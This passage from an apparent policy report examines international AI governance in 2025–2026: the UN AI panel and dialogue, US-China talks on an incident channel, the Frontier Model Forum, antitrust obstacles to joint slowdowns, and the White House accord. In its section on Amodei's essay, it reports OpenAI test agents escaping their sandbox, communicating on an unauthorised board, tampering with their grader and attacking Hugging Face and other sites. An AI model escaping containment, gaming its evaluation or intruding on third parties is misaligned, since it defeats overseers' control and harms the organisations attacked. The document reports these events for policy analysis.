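
The United States also had reasons to be content in August 2025. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", the dialogue produces no negotiated text in its first year, and neither body has its own budget. The American delegation let the resolution pass without a vote. That same morning, it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, so it did not let the AI resolution pass out of habit. It may have found the AI text tolerable, or not worth opposing.

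Technology companies took part from outside. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US-based trade group, argued that the panel had to include people from industry because so much of the expertise is there (CCIA, 2025). The resolution reserves no seats for them, but it bars only UN employees, so up to two people from one developer could serve if they disclosed their interests. Companies also lost the chance to endorse the July declaration alongside governments when it was dropped. The resolution invites the private sector to help pay for both bodies, so a developer may help fund a panel that assesses its products, although it has to do so publicly.

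### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and he recommended 40. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees from the United States, the most that the resolution allows.

On 12 February 2026 the American representative asked for a recorded vote on the whole list. She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who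 it believed helped run a leading state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted". The Star Tribune also quotes her as saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, so a different list of members would probably not have satisfied Washington. Her objection was therefore to the resolution itself, which the United States had let pass in August, and this shows why consensus is poor evidence of support.

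The United States could not stop the appointments in the Assembly, even with 72% of the world's AI compute on its territory, though it could have done so in a forum that decides by consensus. The defeat did it little harm, because the panel does not need American consent to do its work and has no power over American companies. The panel's task is to summarise existing research. If a developer runs ten tests on a new model and publishes only the eight with reassuring results, the panel can analyse those eight but has no right to ask for the other two. The developer can withhold them, and its home state can decide whether anyone else sees them.

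In the debate after the vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" of their work. If the reports focus on access to technology, they will have less room to cover loss of control over AI, but they may find more readers in countries that have little of the technology.

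### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution set the format of the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, almost a year in advance. It allowed up to two days of meetings alongside AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. The program was to include a plenary for governments and other participants, a high-level segment for governments, thematic discussions and a presentation of the panel's annual report. El Salvador and Estonia were the co-chairs, again one developing and one developed country.

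The outcome text is a co-chairs' summary. Like Britain's summary of Bletchley, it needs no one's consent, so the co-chairs can record a proposal that a major power rejects, but no government has agreed to the text or is bound by it. The United States had objected to both the panel and the dialogue in February, before the meeting. In Geneva it had nothing to block or refuse to sign, because a summary requires neither adoption nor signature.

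The resolution admits companies to the plenary as "relevant stakeholders". They can speak there, but they have no formal part in choosing the topics or writing the summary, as the co-chairs do both. Their position is weaker than it was in the EU's provider workshops. This also reflects the low stakes for developers, who have little reason to send their best engineers to discuss a text that will not affect their products.

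The harder bargaining comes in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, have to hold consultations among governments and agree on priorities for international AI governance. This requirement is what remains of the declaration planned in the July draft.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, also spoke. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The Council may invite anyone it considers able to inform it, and the country presiding that month normally proposes the speakers. The invitation therefore probably came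 from France, without objection from the other 14 members.

Amodei made the most specific requests. He wanted "narrow" agreements that every state could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also asked for common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman argued more generally that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public should shape them.

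The ban would add little by itself. Most states have already renounced biological weapons in a 1972 convention, which has no inspectors, and the leading developers say they forbid such use of their models. The testing standards and the reporting mechanism would change more, because they would apply to competitors too. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its models safe. A company that slows down alone loses sales to its rivals, so besides any concern for safety, it has a commercial reason to want the same rule for all.

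Delangue agreed that standards for disclosing incidents were needed, but agreed on little else. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into his company's platform earlier in the year. He said the greatest risk came from unequal access to powerful AI and warned against decisions based on fear. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) reports his argument that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems while defenders rely on open ones. His company's business is open models. The Council thus heard an industry divided over whether developers should release their models openly, a question that had already been difficult at Bletchley.

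Governments held to their familiar positions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice. A day earlier, President Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

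Two American developers had asked for more international rules than the American government would accept. DuPont's support for a treaty helped in the ozone talks because the American government wanted one too. On AI, the companies' support could not replace their government's. The gap between the companies and the government may be smaller than it appears from the speeches, however, because Amodei did not ask for a global regulator. National institutes could apply common tests, and governments could report incidents to one another, without a new body above them.

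Unlike the Assembly, the Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. These are the United States and China, the two states that matter most by the compute formula, and Britain, France and Russia, which hold far less compute. A resolution on frontier AI would need the United States and China to support or at least tolerate it, so one is unlikely as long as the US government believes the UN should not deal with the subject.

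### China's own organisation

China supports the UN bodies, but in July 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted its resolution, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) still described it as a proposal that November in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report. They present it as part of China's contribution to global governance, while recommending a framework centred on the UN.

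The two are compatible in principle. UN membership is automatic for nearly every state, but a new organisation consists of the governments that choose to join, and its founder has a large say in its rules and staff. China could use it to offer developing countries computing power, training and open models, which the UN resolution encourages but does not fund. In return, members might support Chinese positions in the 2027 consultations. American membership seems unlikely after Kratsios's speech. The main difficulty is the US-China divide, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes as growing.

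A forum in China can more easily involve Chinese developers. The 2025 report lists Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax among its members and contributors, and the World Internet Conference report a year later also lists Baidu and Huawei. Neither report lists any of the five leading American developers. The testing session at Bletchley included Western companies but no Chinese ones. The UN is one of the few places where both groups could meet on equal terms.

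### Everyone present, developers at a distance

Guterres argues that the UN panel lets all states discuss AI on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. This benefits, for example, a small country's finance ministry, which can't evaluate a frontier model and may trust a summary by scientists from every region more than one that Britain commissioned or a developer published. If the experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed are right about the low trust in companies, the UN's distance from those companies is partly an advantage.

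The distance becomes a problem when states want to act on what they learn. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on its platform, and the UN panel then called for stronger safeguards. If the company had kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to respond to. A reporting duty would close this gap, but the Assembly can only recommend one, and only a few governments could impose it on the leading developers. The Call for Control, a proposal from autumn 2026, includes a new institution linked to the UN.

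Universal membership is therefore most useful for work that does not need the developers' secrets, such as assessing published evidence, comparing national rules and identifying which countries lack the means to respond to an incident. It can also give a rule wider acceptance after the states with authority over developers have agreed to it. In the ozone treaty, the major producers settled the main terms first, and most developing countries joined after governments had agreed on a fund. The UN process on AI has instead begun with wide membership, while the developers' main home state opposes it.

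## Talks between the United States and China, 2024–2026

The American government opposes a UN role in governing AI but has been willing to discuss the subject directly with China. Together the two countries hold about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. In 2026 their leaders agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and, according to President Trump, "joint guardrails". By late November they had published very little about how these would work.

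### From Geneva to New York

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to a Fudan University chronology. VOV World's *China, US reach five-point consensus following Wang-Blinken meeting* lists the first round of talks among the points the two foreign ministers later agreed on. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's technology companies. The two sides issued no joint text and held no second round during Biden's presidency.

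In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was unusually easy to agree on because governments own the weapons and write their own launch procedures, so they did not need companies' cooperation. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, so each has to take the other's word.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on it between their governments. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

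The talks took four months to arrange. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued the opposite in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Each explanation lets one government present the talks at home as a sign of strength.

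On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Six days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel, but they probably had not had time to agree on its rules.

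### What unofficial experts do before officials meet

Officials rarely met to discuss AI, so experts from different countries did much of the exploratory work in unofficial talks called Track II dialogues. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also attend in a private capacity. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in ChinaTalk before the September summit that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, had counted 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West.

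Experts in these dialogues can test wording that a government is not ready to propose. Suppose American officials want to know whether China would count the theft of a model as an "incident". If they ask formally, they reveal what worries them and risk an official refusal that is hard to reverse. An American professor can instead ask a Chinese colleague who advises a ministry, and both governments can disown the conversation.

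Track II dialogues can also produce shared terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their developers or regulators about any of this. A digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) began more modestly, with a consensus document that describes both American chip policy and China's plans for AI.

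A third task is to find subjects that are safe to discuss. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, wrote *Topics for Track IIs* (2024) on what experts can say about advanced AI without leaking sensitive information. For example, they can discuss which dangers a test should cover without exchanging the test questions, some of which might help someone make a pathogen.

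In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui and colleagues at Oxford compare more than 40 US and Chinese policy and company documents and find overlapping concerns, including transparency and reliability. But the same term can serve different aims. Kimmel points out that "secure and controllable" AI may mean AI that is safe for its users, or a domestic industry that is safe from foreign interference.

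Kimmel also polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated 12 topics for their value and for the chance that an official dialogue would make progress on them. The former officials gave only two topics more than a 50% chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and Kimmel recruited most of it through his own contacts, but the gap suggests that unofficial experts may spend time on agreements their governments would not accept.

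### Whether the experts' ideas reached official texts

To show influence, one would want wording that appeared first in an unofficial statement and had no other likely source. The available examples don't meet this test:

- **Deception and self-copying.** Ministers in Seoul named both dangers two months after the IDAIS scientists did. But Western researchers and developers were already discussing them, and China did not sign the Seoul text.
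- **Human control over AI.** Xi used this phrase in September and November 2026, and IDAIS had put it in the title of a statement from Shanghai in 2025. But the Chinese government had already used it in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month IDAIS first met.
- **Human control over nuclear weapons.** Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI since 2019. But the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise about nuclear decisions in 2022, without China.
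- **Incident reporting.** IDAIS called for it in Venice in 2024, two years before Bessent's proposal. But by then the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had given both governments a reason to want it anyway.

The dialogues may have had more influence through their participants than through their texts, since a participant who later advises a minister already knows which words the other side dislikes. This is plausible but hard to document. In September 2026 Kimmel was still urging governments to get closer to the Track II dialogues, so the connection between governments and the dialogues was probably weak.

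### What the two governments announced in September

The Chinese text below comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American text is a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
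| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| Choice of term | Not mentioned | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

The two texts are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on most of the wording, but they clearly did not agree on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which is not the same as adopting it. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI, so the difference may be harmless. It could cause trouble if a lawyer later argued that an ordinary chatbot was not super intelligent and that the agreement therefore did not cover its failures.

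Trump played down the talks in public while his officials were negotiating. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

### An alert channel without rules

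The September texts do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. The texts also do not say who staffs the channel. Treasury officials would understand a market crash but would need help with a rogue software agent. The two armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so if an agent broke into a military network, the two sides might expect the call on different channels.

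The governments also did not say what must happen after an alert. The country sending it might have to stop the agent, hand over technical records or only answer questions. The country receiving it might promise not to retaliate while it checks. Governments settled much of this for nuclear accidents in a 1986 convention, adopted five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to immediately notify countries that may be affected by a radioactive release, give the time, place and nature of the accident, and answer requests for more information. Each state must also name a contact point available around the clock.

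A crisis hotline does not ensure that the other side will answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a hotline set up for such crises. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The two governments would use the channel mainly to show that an accident was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

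An alert helps only if the other side believes it. In an invented example, China detects 100 intrusions by American AI agents, 80 deliberate and 20 accidental. The United States sends alerts about 12 of the accidents, but also sends false alerts that pass off 16 of the deliberate attacks as accidents. China then receives 28 alerts, of which 12 are true, so an alert raises the chance that an intrusion was accidental from 20% to 43%. Only 8 of the 72 intrusions without an alert are accidents, or 11%, so an intrusion without an alert looks more suspicious than it did before the channel existed.

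### What governments learn from developers

Companies would be responsible for some of that silence, since governments usually depend on them to report accidents. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had said nothing, the American government might have learned of the intrusion from a complaint by Chinese officials.

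In the example, suppose American developers report only 12 of the 20 accidents to Washington, so it can alert China to only those 12. If they reported all 20, Washington could alert China to all of them, and honest alerts would outnumber false ones by 20 to 16. The developers would then have made Washington's alerts more credible, even though the government was no more honest than before.

Governments may also find out from victims, as when Hugging Face disclosed an attack, or from intelligence agencies, which may detect some intrusions. But a victim often can't tell whether an agent acted on instructions. The developer has records that would show this, but neither government can rely on its companies to volunteer them, since the companies may fear lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The White House Accord that leading American developers signed in September is voluntary. China's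 government has wide powers to demand information from companies, but local officials might not want Beijing to hear of an accident.

Kimmel notes that much of the expertise on AI safety sits outside government, in companies, universities and think tanks. He suggests that Washington invite public comments on the talks, as it did when it prepared its Board of Trade with China. Public comments would help choose subjects, but the two governments would need a faster and more confidential way to handle incidents. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both asked the UN Security Council for incident reporting, so the largest American developers might accept a duty to report if their competitors had the same duty.

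### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At Bletchley three years earlier, the organisers had kept China out of the session on testing.

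The official record of the meeting contains much less detail. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and for AI always to remain under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for their overall relationship. The American government had not yet published its own account.

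American officials instead described the results in interviews and at a press briefing. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If China confirmed this, the agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to armed force in general. But Bessent's two statements set different standards. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break the first but might be allowed under the second, since a single interception is probably not a major action. The Chinese account refers only to human control over AI and does not mention armed forces.

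On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews had reported in a headline that he rejected global AI regulation. The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to rules he negotiates himself.

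According to the official record, the Shenzhen meeting added a promise of cooperation to the September agreement but no definition of an incident, contact point or testing procedure. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" promised for November to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the leaders had about an hour to cover AI, trade, Taiwan and Iran.

### Chips as pressure and as something to trade

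On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States issued a rule on chips in foreign data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

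Chips are one of the few things the United States can withhold from China, much as it once withheld access to its market to close the Uruguay Round. China has wanted looser controls on chip exports throughout. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to prevent new controls in May, and Roytburg calls looser controls one of Xi's top requests in September. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

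It is less clear that Washington was using the rule to bargain. Trump had put off tougher limits, explaining that he didn't want to insult China just before arriving there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent complained about delays in restricting them. The timing may therefore reflect a dispute within the administration rather than a plan. The rule also had no visible effect on the AI talks. The meeting went ahead, and Xi's language on human control hardly changed after the rule.

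Trading chips for safety promises would be difficult even for a united government. Suppose the United States allowed China to buy 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise to test all new models for biological risks. Chinese companies could use the chips for years, but the United States would have trouble checking whether the tests were thorough. It could approve the sales in batches and stop if China refused to show results. China would then want similar proof from American developers, who might not agree to provide it.

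Trump has also weakened the offer in advance by telling Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. China may prefer to wait for them, or to make its own, rather than make concessions on AI to get them sooner. Many American officials would object to such a trade because they regard the chip controls themselves as a safety measure. Kimmel would leave chips to the economic talks, but in practice there is little separation between the two subjects because Bessent leads on both.

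### A necessary core, or a deal that leaves others out

Supporters of a two-state deal argue that no limit on frontier AI can work without the United States and China, and that others could join once the two had settled the main terms. The ozone negotiations roughly followed this order. Kimmel describes an ambitious version, Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029.

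He doubts that China would accept it. He argues that China seems to want to catch up in nuclear weapons rather than negotiate limits while it is behind, and that it may see a pause in AI as a covert way to contain it. Matt Clifford thought that being behind had made China more willing to come to Bletchley. Both can be right, because a country that is behind loses very little by attending a meeting, while a freeze could keep it behind. Some American critics distrust even modest talks, which they say let China stall while giving up almost nothing. Kimmel concedes much of this but thinks the two governments share an interest in keeping terrorists away from biological and chemical weapons. They could start with those weapons and leave censorship and chips aside.

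Governments outside the talks have different worries. Roytburg reports that at the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned against using safety measures to withhold technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 29 countries in July 2026. A deal between Washington and Beijing could restrict models that these countries hoped to use, without giving them a say. The November chip rule is already a small-scale example, since data centres in five other countries bear part of the burden of the dispute between the United States and China.

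The incident channel excludes other countries more directly. Australia was the victim in one of the OpenAI cases, but it would receive no alert through a line between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could open the channel to any state that an accident might affect, as the nuclear convention does. But if an alert describes the software flaw that an agent exploited, each additional recipient increases the risk that someone will use the flaw before engineers repair it. The sender could reduce that risk by warning the victim at once and telling other governments after the repair.

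## Developers among themselves and with the White House, 2023–2026

The US government depends on developers to learn of AI accidents. Developers already tell one another about some dangers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In September 2026, several of their chief executives said that the industry should slow down. American competition law makes it risky for them to agree on how to do so, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Later that month, however, he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

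### What rivals tell one another

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced a second group of eight that September. Soon after the July commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing the forum to six members, all of them American.

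In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Anthropic finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, the same prompt may well work on Google's and OpenAI's models. Sharing it privately lets all three companies block it before it spreads. None of them loses customers by doing so, which makes this an easy subject for competitors to agree on.

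By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of such prompts and used what they learned to write guidance and build test data, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share or how quickly. Sharing only among members can also leave other victims unwarned. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, was not one of the six, so a warning shared only among them would not have reached it.

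In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing and incident reporting are different tools, and that a mechanism designed for both may serve neither. The distinction has some merit, since a rival developer needs the dangerous prompt itself within hours, while a government needs to know who was harmed, why the safeguards failed and what the company has changed since. But it also benefits the Forum's members, because what they tell one another in confidence leaves no record that a regulator or a court could easily use.

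### Why competition law restricts talks on slowing down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown in AI development as an agreement to limit output or hold back innovation. A good motive may not help the developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

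A developer can therefore tell a rival that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, and it can decide on its own to delay a model. But two developers face legal trouble if they promise each other to delay their models until June. This probably helps explain why the forum's agreement is so narrow.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of a research venture against the harm to competition, and it lowers the damages faced by companies that notify the authorities in advance. Holland & Knight thinks the Act would only partly protect a slowdown, and suggests that companies work with the government and perhaps seek a new exemption from Congress. Even with an exemption, it adds, companies would face other risks, including those from private lawsuits and their duties to shareholders.

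Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver in September 2026 so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can let inspectors in on its own but needs its rivals' agreement to set a joint limit.

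In early October, Holland & Knight still treated an antitrust exemption as something for companies to seek. Neither the four controls in the White House accord nor the timetable announced for them in December includes one. A US exemption would not protect companies in Europe, where the European Commission applies its own competition rules to agreements that affect the EU market.

### Amodei's three steps

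The request for a waiver followed several accidents over the summer. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Most were running an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them, and hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

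In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer with "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
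3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He divided the third step into four levels of increasing difficulty. The first is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, which he also proposed to the UN Security Council later that month. The second is testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, and the third is a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves. The fourth is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

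The same article makes a strong objection to the speed limit. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground ones, which they could not detect. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks much like one that is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that developers might get round limits on inputs such as computing power. Embedded evaluators could see what a training run is for, so his first step might make the second checkable among American companies. It would do little to make the third checkable unless China also admitted evaluators.

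### Who matched which promise

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote only "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

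| Developer | Response to the essay | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its chief executive wrote it | Promised alone | Signed |
| OpenAI | Supported pacing | Promised in reply | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | Supported it in three words | No promise reported | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Supported a variation | No promise reported | Google signed |
| Meta | Not among the reported supporters | No promise reported | Signed |

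Anthropic's pledge drew in one rival within days. The three other leading developers did not agree to embedded evaluators, but all of them accepted some form of outside assessment in the accord 17 days later. Anthropic's example may have contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much, because by then the accidents had embarrassed several of these companies and the president was asking them to sign.

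Amodei believes that such examples spread. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on how Anthropic uses recruitment to spread them. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. thezvi accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful models, which pushes its rivals to race too.

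Recruitment may be enough to spread a practice that burdens companies little, such as hosting evaluators, but a company that slows down alone loses much more. Suppose two developers each gain 4 if both slow down and nothing if neither does, while one that slows down alone loses 5. If the one that carries on gains 3, each prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do so, and evaluators who can confirm that the other is slowing down may be all they need. If the one that carries on gains 6, each has a reason to cheat even when it trusts the other, and only a penalty would stop it. Nobody knows which case the leading developers are in. OpenAI's promise to host evaluators isn't evidence either way, because OpenAI can keep it without slowing down.

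Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Developers could take the first step without his support, but they would have no protection if they took the second.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about a page long. Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the companies on 3 December and announced dates for those layers.

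| Promise in September | Date announced in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
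| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the New Delhi declaration, which had none. Outsiders can find out whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds, because publishing the findings is not among the four promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet regularly to work on standards.

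Listed companies control their accounts in a similar way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. But American law requires those audits, auditors apply common accounting rules, and a public body inspects the auditors. The AI companies have adopted the structure without any of these. An auditor might report that a company fully follows its own procedures even if they are weak.

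The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with a June order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

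It is not publicly known who drafted the accord. The best clue is how officials prepared the testing rules under the June order. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. In negotiating terms, the three companies were a caucus commenting on a chair's text. They asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In A/B testing, a developer gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Officials then went through the framework with several companies in August but declined to publish it (Fortune, 2026), so outside researchers could not comment on it.

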